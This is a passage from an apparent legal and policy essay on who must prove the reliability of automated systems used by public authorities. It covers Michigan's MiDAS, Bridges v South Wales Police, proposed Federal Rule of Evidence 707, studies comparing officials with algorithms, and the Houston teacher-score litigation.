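This is a good account of what the *Mathews* test needs, but courts may not follow it. In *Mathews* itself the Court looked at how often officials reversed their decisions on appeal, called such figures relevant but not controlling, and upheld the procedure. The litigation over Michigan's MiDAS system also went against this argument. In the federal case the judge declined to let the accused claimants sue as a class, which left four plaintiffs. In 2023 an appeals court held that the agency's supervisors were immune from suit because no earlier case had clearly established that the notices and appeals they offered were inadequate. The court treated the software's fraud finding as an internal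 step that took nothing from anyone. Ho and colleagues complain that the judges examined the wording of notices but did not examine the design of the system. They also read the parallel state case, *Bauserman*, as a finding that untested automated decisions violated Michigan's constitution. The 2022 ruling was narrower and allowed claimants to seek damages on their allegation that the state had taken their money without proper notice and a hearing.

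The ban on arbitrary action comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies and has counterparts in the states. A court can set aside a decision if the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". An agency that adopts a fraud detector without asking how many honest people it will accuse seems to fit that description. However, the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that courts may not invent procedures that the Act does not require, so a judge probably cannot order a particular test. Ho and colleagues point to *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), in which a court struck down a financial regulator's rule because the regulator had not properly assessed the rule's likely effects. A statute specifically required that regulator to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation. Ho and colleagues suggest that the duty in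 benefits statutes to decide claims accurately and on time could serve the same purpose. It might, though a duty to be accurate is much vaguer.

Procurement law comes closest to explicitly requiring agencies to show that a system is reliable. Federal purchasing rules require agencies to describe the testing planned for each major phase of a system, allow them to demand a trial of an unproven product, and direct them to inspect purchases before accepting them. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office goes further by requiring agencies to test proposed AI systems when choosing a vendor. But these federal purchasing rules do not apply directly to states, which run food assistance and unemployment insurance. California requires an evaluation after any computer contract worth more than $500,000, using a form with yes-or-no boxes for whether the work was on time, within budget and up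 to the contract's standards. Claimants like Dana usually cannot challenge a breach of purchasing rules, though losing bidders often can.

The three arguments show that an agency that skips evaluation takes a legal risk. But none yet gives claimants a dependable right to see evaluation results, or to win because the agency did no evaluation.

### Replacing a presumption of fraud with a presumption of need

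Michigan law already required the state to prove fraud, but in practice the MiDAS software shifted the burden to the people it accused. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes a system that did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, worked from incomplete data and sent notices that led people to admit to fraud without meaning to. The state then demanded repayment with penalties of 400 percent. More than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy.

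Gilman, a law professor who runs a legal clinic in Baltimore, calls the assumption behind such systems "fraud-first". American welfare agencies had long treated poor people as likely cheats and subjected them to home searches, drug tests and fingerprinting. But before the pandemic, most of what officials called fraud came from honest mistakes with complicated rules or from theft by insiders such as caseworkers. A detector built on the fraud-first assumption flags every mismatch in the data as a sign of dishonesty. Gilman proposes a "support-first" model instead, which starts from the claimant's dignity and rights.

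In Dana's case, a fraud-first system uses the averaged wages to accuse Dana of fraud. A support-first authority would look for an ordinary explanation for the mismatch, such as a lost job, and keep paying until it had evidence that Dana had hidden wages. Australia's Robodebt scheme took the fraud-first approach, averaging annual income much as Dana's authority did and leaving recipients to disprove the debts.

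Gilman's proposed presumption of need goes beyond proof of reliability. Even a well-tested system can make people defend themselves whenever a number looks odd, and the presumption governs how the authority must behave while they do so. It is a principle for designing a whole programme rather than a rebuttable presumption that a tribunal could apply, so statutes and agency rules would have to supply the details.

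One objection is that fraud has become much more serious. Gilman accepts that criminal groups stole between $100 billion and $135 billion in pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11 to 15 percent of everything paid, often using stolen identities and automated claims. An agency that presumed need in every case would have paid the thieves faster. But those thefts were a matter of identity, which an agency can check at the start without presuming that real claimants lie about their earnings. Identity checks also harm people, including eligible people without the right documents, and a presumption of need does not determine how strict the checks should be.

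### *Bridges* and the duty to look for bias

A British case gives a claimant a remedy for the failure to investigate, which American law so far does not. From 2017 South Wales Police used cameras and software called AFR Locate to scan faces in crowds and compare them with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued after he was near the cameras on a shopping street in Cardiff and later at a protest outside an arms fair.

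One of Bridges's claims relied on the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. He argued that facial recognition software can produce more false matches for women and people from ethnic minorities, and that the police had never checked whether theirs did. The High Court rejected this claim in 2019, partly because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased.

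The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). It too found no clear evidence of bias, but it held that Bridges did not need any, because the duty concerns the process an authority follows. The police had breached it by never trying to satisfy themselves, either directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex. The court also upheld two of his other claims, including one that the legal rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where.

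The police said an officer had reviewed the alerts and seen no sign of bias. The court pointed out that he could examine only the people who had triggered an alert, because the system deleted the images of everyone else almost at once. In a hypothetical example, the cameras scan 9,000 white people and 1,000 black people and produce 45 false alerts in each group. Someone who looks only at the alerts sees equal numbers, but the false alert rate is 0.5 percent for white people and 4.5 percent for black people.

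The police also relied on the manufacturer, whose witness said that the company had trained the software on a balanced set of faces but would not release the details for commercial reasons. The court found the secrecy understandable but said that it did not help the police, since a public authority cannot delegate the equality duty. On this reasoning, an authority that knows only what its vendor tells it has not met the duty. The court also found that having an officer check each match before approaching anyone was not enough.

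Bridges still had to show that the police had failed to investigate, although the police's own evidence showed it, so *Bridges* did not reverse the burden of proof in the ordinary sense. The equality duty covers characteristics such as race, sex and disability, so it would not help Dana unless the averaging rule fell more heavily on one of those groups. An authority that did investigate and found some bias could in principle explain its reasons and carry on, although it might then face a claim for discrimination. Bridges won a declaration but no damages.

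The ruling seems to have led to some testing. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test their software. It reported in 2023 that differences between groups were not statistically significant at the settings the forces were using. It also found that at lower thresholds the software produced more false matches for black people, a finding officers could not have reached by reviewing past alerts.

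### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would put the burden of proving reliability on the party that offers an AI system's output at trial. Rule 702 already requires a party that calls an expert witness to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the expert's opinion is reliable, including when the expert has used AI. It does not clearly apply when nobody calls an expert, for example when an officer who ran a facial recognition search presents the match without knowing how the software works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes for the federal judiciary, proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases.

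Under the proposal, if the output would count as expert testimony had a person given it, the party offering it must establish four things:

1. It will help the judge or jury.
2. It is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The third requirement is that the authority prove the system is reliable overall, and the fourth is that it also prove the system is reliable in the individual case. A fraud score with an excellent record could therefore still fail the fourth if the authority could not show that the method suited a claimant with irregular earnings.

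The committee asked for comments between August 2025 and February 2026 and received 59 by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought the original phrase "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that the phrase could cover location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others feared that the cost of experts would favour the richer side. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, thought the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, and several critics worried that it would let courts admit AI output without an expert.

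People also disagreed about whether parties were already offering AI output as evidence without an expert. A witness whose testimony appears in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) had searched the case law and found nobody trying to do so with a generative AI system's conclusions. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already doing so with AI output, especially in criminal cases, and a federal public defender told the committee the same. Both sides may be right, since the witness searched only for generative AI and many disputes over evidence never produce a published ruling.

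The committee's staff prepared three new versions. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge admitted the evidence, and another also required the expert to testify at trial. Members preferred a middle version, which changed the published rule in these ways:

| | Published draft, August 2025 | Preferred redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Machine-generated" evidence | The product of "artificial intelligence" |
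| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required to show reliability, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the text of the rule | Required |

Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate might replace an expert. The note also says that when nobody can explain a system, a court should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown the output to be reliable, unless an expert can describe how the developers trained the system and studies show that it seldom errs. Judges would consider, among other things, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system and whether the opponent had received enough information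 about how it works.

The Justice Department, which brings federal prosecutions, said it would prefer to have no Rule 707 and that judges could manage with their existing powers. On May 7, 2026, the committee agreed unanimously to take the preferred version to a conference of technologists and lawyers in the autumn. The changes were large enough that any new draft would need another round of public comment.

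That conference met in Boston on October 15. Panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, had asked the committee to consider whether a jury can properly test evidence that passes the threshold if there is no expert to cross-examine (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). On November 3, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the usual timetable suggests that a draft published in summer 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

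Ontario may move sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the attorney general a proposal that would require parties in civil cases to disclose the AI system they used, how it was trained and what prompts they gave it, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The Toronto Lawyers' Association thinks existing rules could already cover AI-generated evidence, which is also the US Justice Department's position on Rule 707.

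Rule 707 would not directly affect most people in Dana's position. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in federal courts, and agency hearings on benefits generally follow looser rules that allow a printout as evidence without anyone having to show that the system is reliable.

### Definitions, cost and the manual alternative

Defining AI was difficult in Boston partly because the definition started from the technology. The redraft covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". That would probably include MiDAS, but it might exclude Horizon, because a branch balance looks like plain arithmetic. An averaging rule like the one used to accuse Dana could be excluded for the same reason. The narrower definition addresses the complaint about surveillance footage but leaves out some of the software that has done the most harm.

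A duty on public authorities could instead apply whenever they rely on a system's output to stop a payment, demand money or accuse someone, whether the output comes from a language model or a spreadsheet. Nobody would need to decide what counts as AI. People would still argue about what "rely on" means, since authorities often say that an official made the decision.

Cost is a serious objection to any rule that demands fresh proof in every case, as section 69 did in English criminal trials, but proof about a system can serve many cases. If a system handles 400,000 claims a year, a $200,000 evaluation would cost 50 cents a claim. For a small council with 500 claims, it would cost $400 a claim. Authorities that buy the same product could share the expense, as Nevada and West Virginia might with the SAS tool they both use, though a tool that works on one state's caseload may do worse on another's.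 Ho and colleagues would also match the effort to the risk. Software that reads scanned documents would get basic accuracy tests and spot checks, and software that decides claims would get the most demanding evaluation.

Rule 707 applies to whoever offers the evidence, so a claimant who used an AI tool to find a pattern in the agency's mistakes might need an expert too. A duty on authorities would avoid that cost.

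The objection that agencies will keep worse manual methods is harder to answer. Missouri's food-assistance agency denied people benefits for missing interviews that its own understaffing had made almost impossible to arrange. One office had a line out of the door and a wait of more than two hours. In 2024 a federal judge found that the agency had violated due process and ordered monitoring of its performance. New software did not cause these failures. If the law requires evidence only from agencies that automate, an agency like Missouri's can avoid the requirement by keeping its existing methods. Ho and colleagues concede that this is a serious concern.

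They propose several limits on the duty. Agencies could run pilots without a full evaluation, provided few claimants were involved and a reliable fallback existed. An agency that had never measured its staff's accuracy could do so while it introduced the software. Courts would ask whether the agency's approach to evaluation was reasonable but would not prescribe a method. The proposal would also put more weight on monitoring after launch than on tests before it, to avoid penalising agencies that modernise.

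That last suggestion is in tension with their argument that due process requires evaluation before full-scale deployment. An agency that relies mainly on monitoring learns its error rate after the system has already harmed people, and MiDAS ran for about two years before the scale of its mistakes became public. A pilot in which staff check every flag before anyone loses money avoids most of that harm. It is also reasonable to ask for less proof beforehand when a tool can only speed up approvals, since its mistakes will rarely leave an eligible family without food.

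Strict demands for proof can delay useful systems, as may have happened at the IRS. In 1989 the agency tried software that guided telephone staff through the questions to ask a taxpayer, and preliminary results suggested that accuracy improved by 21 percent. Government auditors found that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further money until the agency did more testing. If the software worked, some taxpayers got wrong answers during the delay that it would have prevented. The IRS could at least compare accuracy with and without the software, because it already knew how often its staff were wrong. Most agencies that decide benefits claims by hand know much less about their own error rates.

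## The view that a system need only do better than what it replaces

Software in public offices usually takes over work from people who also make mistakes. Those who hold this view would let an authority use a system once it does better than the officials or procedure it replaces, even if it is still wrong fairly often. If staff wrongly refuse 10 percent of eligible claimants and the software would wrongly refuse 6 percent, an authority that waits for software that wrongly refuses only 1 percent will wrongly refuse 4 more of every 100 eligible claimants in the meantime.

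American constitutional law gives this view some support, because the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test compares an existing procedure with possible safeguards. Ho and colleagues therefore want agencies to have benchmarks that show whether officials or software pose the greater risk.

Delay strengthens the case for this view, because an error rate leaves out people who are still waiting. In an invented example, 10,000 eligible people claim a benefit. Staff wrongly refuse 500 of them and keep another 4,000 waiting for two months. Software would decide every claim within days but wrongly refuse 700. If it takes six months to reverse a refusal on appeal, claimants go without money for a total of 11,000 months under the staff and 4,200 under the software, so the software does much less harm despite making more mistakes. The result could reverse if the software also accused people of fraud and demanded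 penalties, as Michigan's MiDAS system did.

### What the figures on human administration measure

Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 officials handled nearly half of food-assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. The figure comes from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the programme. USDA explains that each state reviews a sample of cases in which it denied, suspended or ended benefits, and federal staff recheck some of them. The national error rate was 44.52 percent, and state rates ranged from 9.34 percent in South Dakota to 87.10 percent in Alaska, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024).

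The 44.52 percent rate is not the share of these households that should have received benefits, because it also counts late decisions and notices that a household could not easily understand. It therefore includes ineligible people who got an unclear notice. The rate may also miss other failures, since a denial for a missed interview can look correct on paper. Missouri, whose agency lost in court over such denials, had a rate of 17.20 percent, the fourth lowest in the country.

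The figures on unemployment benefits mostly measure speed. Just before the pandemic, states made about 90 percent of first payments within three weeks. Claims then rose to as much as 33 times their usual number, and the share paid that quickly fell to nearly 50 percent and did not pass 80 percent again until 2023. Early in the pandemic, around 250,000 people, or 10 percent of initial applicants, waited more than seventy days. These figures cover people the states eventually paid, so they do not show how many the states wrongly refused.

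The Labor Department also audits 60 to 100 decisions per state each quarter. The share that passed fell from over 80 percent to below 60 percent, although a decision can fail because the official gave poor reasons for the right result.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated pandemic unemployment fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) covers payments from April 2020 to May 2023 and relies on a statistical sample, with estimates to fill the gaps. According to GAO, states had reported finding only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments. Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reported the Labor Department's objection that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud". Even a much lower figure would be serious, but it is weak evidence that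 software would judge claimants better than staff do, because it counts only money lost to fraud during an emergency, and a detector that stopped all of that fraud could still accuse thousands of honest people.

### Officials and algorithms on the same decisions

The figures above describe officials alone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal courts, separates three questions that people often confuse: whether an algorithm predicts well, whether it predicts better than officials, and whether officials decide better when they have it. A tool can predict well but less accurately than officials, and even a tool that predicts better than they do won't change their decisions if they ignore its advice.

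Brazil offers a rare comparison of benefit refusals by staff and by software. The federal audit court found faults in 13.20 percent of refusals made by staff at the national social security agency, INSS, in 2023 and in 10.94 percent of those made by its software between January and May 2024, according to the newspaper Correio da Manhã (2025). Both rates exceeded the court's limit. The software did slightly better, but the periods differ and the audit excluded some claims, including those for disability. The auditors also found inconsistencies that could lead to a wrong refusal in 28.64 percent of cases, the news site Anota Manaus reported. If one in twelve of those cases proved wrong, and the staff refusals contained no such doubtful cases, the software's advantage would disappear.

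A system with a lower error rate than staff can still make more wrongful refusals if it refuses more claims. Brazil's comptroller general, CGU, linked automatic analysis to a rise in the share of claims refused. Suppose staff refuse 400 of every 1,000 claims and software refuses 600. At the audit court's error rates, about 53 of the staff's refusals and about 66 of the software's would be faulty.

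Sweden's public employment service provides some of the best recent evidence in favour of an algorithm. Its software predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends a support programme for those at highest risk of long unemployment, but a caseworker makes the decision. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer 2025) uses records from 2022 to estimate what would have happened if every caseworker had followed the software. This was possible because the booking system matched jobseekers with caseworkers more or less at random. The main measure was employment among people left to look for work on their own, since a high rate means that the service correctly picked out those who needed no help. The caseworkers' rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than the algorithm's would have been, and only 20 percent of them beat it. Their departures from its advice also lowered employment. Rambjer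 doubts that poor prediction is the whole explanation, because the caseworkers seem to have been pursuing other aims too.

Studies of tax and customs inspections have had mixed results, some of them favorable to algorithms. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* cites research in Italy estimating that detected evasion rose by 38 percent when cases chosen by an algorithm replaced the least productive 10 percent of audits. It also cites results from Paraguay suggesting that a risk algorithm raised the share of inspected shipments with fraud from 18 to 73 percent while cutting full inspections by about 70 percent. By those figures, 100 inspections used to catch 18 frauds and stop 82 honest importers, and the 30 that replace them catch about 22 and stop about 8. A system like that would be better for both the authority and the people it inspects.

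Tax inspectors in Senegal chose audits better than an algorithm did. In an experiment reported in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), inspectors chose half of the country's annual tax audits and a simple risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 47 percent less evasion, were less cost-effective, and were 17 percentage points less likely to be carried out. Bachas and colleagues estimate that a machine-learning model would have improved the result only moderately, and point to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. An authority therefore cannot rely on Senegal's result if its country has good records, or on Italy's if its country has poor ones.

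### When an official still makes the decision

In most of these settings an official makes the final decision, so the software should be judged by whether officials do better with it than without it. Two randomised trials have tested this, one on bail and one on child protection.

In the bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to release each arrested person on a signed promise or require a cash deposit. In about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation computed from the person's age and criminal record. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, counted two kinds of decision as mistakes: requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, and not requiring it from someone who then missed court or committed a crime. No study of this kind can observe how a person required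 to pay would have behaved otherwise. But the random selection let the researchers estimate the difference in mistakes between cases with and without the recommendation, and put limits on how well the recommendations alone would have done.

Having the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. Even when shown the recommendation, the judge departed from it in about a quarter of cases.

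An earlier study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, had much more hopeful results. It compared judges with a machine-learning model, using the fact that courts assigned cases at random to strict and lenient judges. In a simulation, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. But those results came from simulating a more advanced model, while the trial tested a simple points-based score that a judge could ignore. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

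Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a Colorado county where teams decide each morning which reported families to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that the authorities would later remove the child from home. Over the following months, children in that group had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also improved slightly, and that improvement only just reached statistical significance.

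The score left out the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud, so the workers and the score each drew on information the other lacked. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but they could not test the score alone because the law required people to decide. Their result is good evidence for this tool in this county, but it would be poor evidence for a score that repeats what officials already know.

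An authority that tests only its software has not tested the whole system it will run. Nevada's contract for its appeals tool measures the quality of the drafts, but claimants receive the rulings that referees sign. Nevada would need a separate test to find out whether the referees catch the tool's mistakes.

### The same mistake, thousands of times

Two offices can have the same error rate and do very different amounts of harm. If 200 caseworkers each get 5 percent of claims wrong, the mistakes are scattered, and a claimant who reapplies may reach someone who gets it right. Software that averages annual pay will misjudge a claimant with irregular earnings every time she applies, along with everyone who has a similar pattern of earnings. One faulty update can also ruin a system that did well in last year's comparison.

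Defenders of the comparative view reply that a repeated mistake is easier to spot, and that one correction fixes it for everybody, whereas no single correction can fix the mistakes of 200 caseworkers. Officials also share mistakes. The judges in Kleinberg's study tended to treat a serious current charge as a sign of high risk even when the rest of the record suggested otherwise. This reply is strong only if someone is looking for the fault. A fair comparison has to include how long each kind of mistake lasts, because a mistake that harms 1,000 people for a month does less damage than one that harms 100 people for two years.

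### Fewer errors, different people

A system can make fewer errors overall than the staff it replaces and still leave some people worse off. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 eligible claimants, spread evenly, and software wrongly refuses only 60. If all 60 are among the 150 claimants with irregular earnings, that group's risk of a wrong refusal rises from 10 to 40 percent, while everyone else's falls to zero.

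Replacing one model with another can change who is flagged, as replacing staff with software can. Bach and co-authors built several models on German records to predict long-term unemployment. The models performed competitively but differed considerably in whom they flagged. In Sweden, an algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers shifted places towards native Swedes, whose employment then fell, while immigrants' employment did not change. When Amsterdam piloted a welfare model, it also found that bias had moved between groups.

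An authority has good reason not to reject software merely because its mistakes harm different people, since the people whom staff wrongly refused deserved their money just as much. It should still compare results group by group, because a better total can hide a group that the change leaves much worse off.

### The missing baseline

The comparison requires a measure of how well the old method performed, and authorities seldom have one. Employment services commonly sort jobseekers using rules based on experience, and Junquera and Kern note in *From rules to forests* that people rarely test how well those rules predict. According to Axios, Arkansas had not even projected how large the cuts from its home-care algorithm would be.

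Agencies can measure performance. INSS (2026) told journalists that its regular quality study rated 84 percent of its claims analysis as compliant in 2025. In *Predicting Re-Employment*, van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023) collected predictions about the same German jobseekers from caseworkers, a machine-learning model and the jobseekers themselves. But a baseline may not be enough to show whether a new system does better. INSS finished moving to newer platforms in 2026, and the audit court still lacked enough evidence to confirm any concrete performance gain, according to JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS*.

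Some studies use the officials' own decisions as the right answer. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested whether language models' rankings of homeless households predicted who received intensive help, and found that they were less predictive than standard scores. This means the models disagreed with caseworkers, who may have been wrong. In work that depends on professional judgement, there may be no better measure. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that models could not reliably pick out the casenotes relevant to a family's goals, especially in complicated cases, because this required social workers' discretion.

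An authority also has some choice over what it compares a system with. Unemployment offices looked so bad in 2020 that almost any software would have improved on them. According to Ho and colleagues, federal funding for running those offices had fallen by about 32 percent in real terms over the previous decade. A fairer test might compare the software with the same office if it had spent the same money on staff. West Virginia's $900,000 for its scoring tool might have paid a dozen caseworkers for a year.

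### Who has to produce the comparison

The comparative view requires the evidence to meet a lower standard than near-perfection, but it does not settle who bears the burden of proof. If the state had the burden, a claim by Michigan in 2013 that MiDAS was better than its investigators would have failed without a study to support it, but if claimants had the burden, MiDAS would have stayed in use until one of them proved that the investigators did better.

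Claimants could hardly do that. Dana cannot assign half of the state's cases to caseworkers at random, and she cannot see the records of people whom staff refused before the software arrived. The authority can do both, so the argument from access to evidence places the burden of proof on it here too. People who favour the comparative view may object that this brings back the double standard they criticise, since nobody makes the old office prove anything. Running the old and new methods side by side for a few months would largely answer this objection, because the authority would measure both and could keep whichever does better.

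## The view that an accurate system is not enough because someone must answer

On the comparative view, an authority has reason enough to use software if tests show that it makes fewer mistakes than the authority's staff. People who hold the fourth view think the authority still owes something to everyone it decides about, including those it decides about correctly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" for a public agency, because the state claims a right to govern through rules and reasons.

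### What accountability consists of

People often use "accountability" to mean little more than good behaviour. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compares the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or agency, and a forum, such as a court, auditor or parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences, such as fines, bad publicity or a minister's resignation. If no consequence is possible, the actor is only providing information. Publishing a system's error rate likewise does not make an authority accountable, because no particular body has to read the figure and respond to it.

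A correct output supplies almost none of this. A claimant who receives the right amount still does not know who chose the method, why it was acceptable or whom she could ask. The same conduct can also produce both right and wrong results. The averaging rule that led to the accusation against Dana gives the right monthly figure for the 95 claimants in 100 whose pay is steady. The authority applied it to all 100 without checking whose pay was steady, so it has no better justification for the 95 right figures than for the five wrong ones.

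It can also be hard to identify who should answer. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with software that does not suit the post. She is poorly trained and short of time, and her managers expect her to use the tool. She can honestly say that it looked fair and accurate, but that is not a good reason for rejecting anyone, and her managers owe the applicant no explanation. Bovens's simplest answer is to hold the organisation as a whole to account, so that the applicant does not have to work out who did what. Whether individuals or vendors should also be held responsible is a separate question.

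### Two agencies and 10,000 decisions

Agencies A and B each make 10,000 decisions. Agency A errs in 100 of them. It gives no reasons and hears no appeals, so all 100 mistakes stand. Agency B errs in 1,000 but explains its decisions and hears appeals. It ends up with fewer wrong decisions than Agency A only if appeals correct more than 90 percent of its mistakes.

Few appeal systems could manage that. If half of the people harmed by B's mistakes appeal and 80 percent of them win, *r* is 40 percent and 600 mistakes remain. If 95 percent appeal and 95 percent of those win, B does only slightly better than A. People who appeal also have to wait for their money.

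The threshold depends on how far apart the two agencies' initial error rates are. If B made only 200 mistakes, it would need to correct just over half of them to end up more accurate than A, so reasons and appeals can sometimes be worth having for accuracy alone. With the original figures, they are not. A claimant who did not know how her case would turn out might well prefer A, where her risk of a wrong final decision is 1 percent, to B, where it is 6 percent if *r* is 40 percent. Anyone who objects to A needs a reason that does not depend only on the final number of mistakes.

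### Respect, lawful authority and errors nobody measures

One such reason is respect for the person. An authority that refuses someone money without saying why treats her as a file. Explanations also help people whose refusal was correct. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates contesting a decision, which a person does when she thinks it is wrong, from seeking recourse, which she does when she accepts it and wants to know how to get a different result. Someone who learns that her income was $20 over the limit can apply again when her hours fall. Agency A decides correctly but doesn't give her this information.

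It is harder to argue that respect is worth 500 extra wrong decisions. A claimant can reasonably prefer the right money to a considerate letter. But real authorities seldom face the choice in this example, because A could give reasons and hear appeals without becoming less accurate. Respect is a strong reason for A to do so, but a weak reason to prefer B if A does not.

Another argument for this view rests on lawful authority, since an official may refuse or reclaim money only because a legislature gave the agency that power, on certain terms. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a vendor whose chief executive has better principles than the government and builds them into its software, while officials do not understand how it works. The community is better off, but no one citizens can vote out chose those principles. On this argument, officials owe the public an account as part of democratic self-government,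 whether or not giving one improves results.

Calo and Citron (2020) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that American legislatures delegate power to agencies because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to individual circumstances. An agency that buys a system it cannot explain gives up both, and they ask why a legislature that favoured automation would not hire the software company itself. Courts sometimes enforce a similar principle. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor introduced a proprietary algorithm. The court objected that the vendor had used no "ascertainable standards" and had given no individual reasons.

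A government could answer the objection to the imaginary vendor by publishing its principles and openly adopting them. Lawful authority is therefore a good reason to make rules in public, but it does not obviously require a personal explanation in every case.

The remaining reason to require accountability is that it finds errors nobody is measuring. The example assumed the agency knew that A makes 100 mistakes, but an agency that hears no complaints may not know how many its system makes. If A actually made 700, B would do better even if it corrected only 40 percent of its own. In Arkansas, a home-care algorithm cut one amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". According to Calo and Citron, the agency and its partners admitted in court that they had missed errors in the algorithm that the people suing them had found.

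This is still an argument about accuracy, and an audit of randomly chosen cases would address much of it. An auditor is also a forum in Bovens's sense, so Agency A could become accountable through audits without hearing any appeals. But an auditor who checks whether the software followed its rule would find nothing wrong with Dana's averaged wages, so someone also has to be willing to hear from Dana that she earned nothing in August.

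### The Houston teachers' scores

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated its teachers partly with a score calculated by SAS, whose product now scores food-assistance cases in Nevada and West Virginia. The software compared the progress of each teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then adjusted the difference for statistical uncertainty. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and 20 to 25 percent of those teachers left in each of three years. Education Week (2017) reported that the teachers' union had sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

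Nobody in Houston could check a teacher's score. SAS kept its formulas and code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not audit the results. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it would not recalculate a single score. Doing so would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's score too. The judge, Stephen Smith, called this "house-of-cards fragility". Because each score depended on all the others, a teacher would have needed everyone's data to check her own.

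Smith ruled against the teachers on whether the scores measured good teaching. The Constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and its purpose, which "blunt tools" can satisfy, and the teachers' own expert had accepted that the scores were related to a teacher's effect on test results. But Smith treated whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly as a separate question, and he refused to dismiss that claim because teachers had no meaningful way to find out. He did not require them to prove that any score was wrong. He relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested because they no longer existed.

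The opinion supports this view only in part. Smith cited the Supreme Court's statement in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978) that fair procedure should reduce mistakes and also make people feel that the government has treated them fairly. But his conclusion rested mainly on the risk of mistakes, which nobody could measure. If an independent audit had shown that the scores were correct, the teachers' claim would have been much weaker. Whether to dismiss teachers over test results would still have been an open question, which the judge left to the school board.

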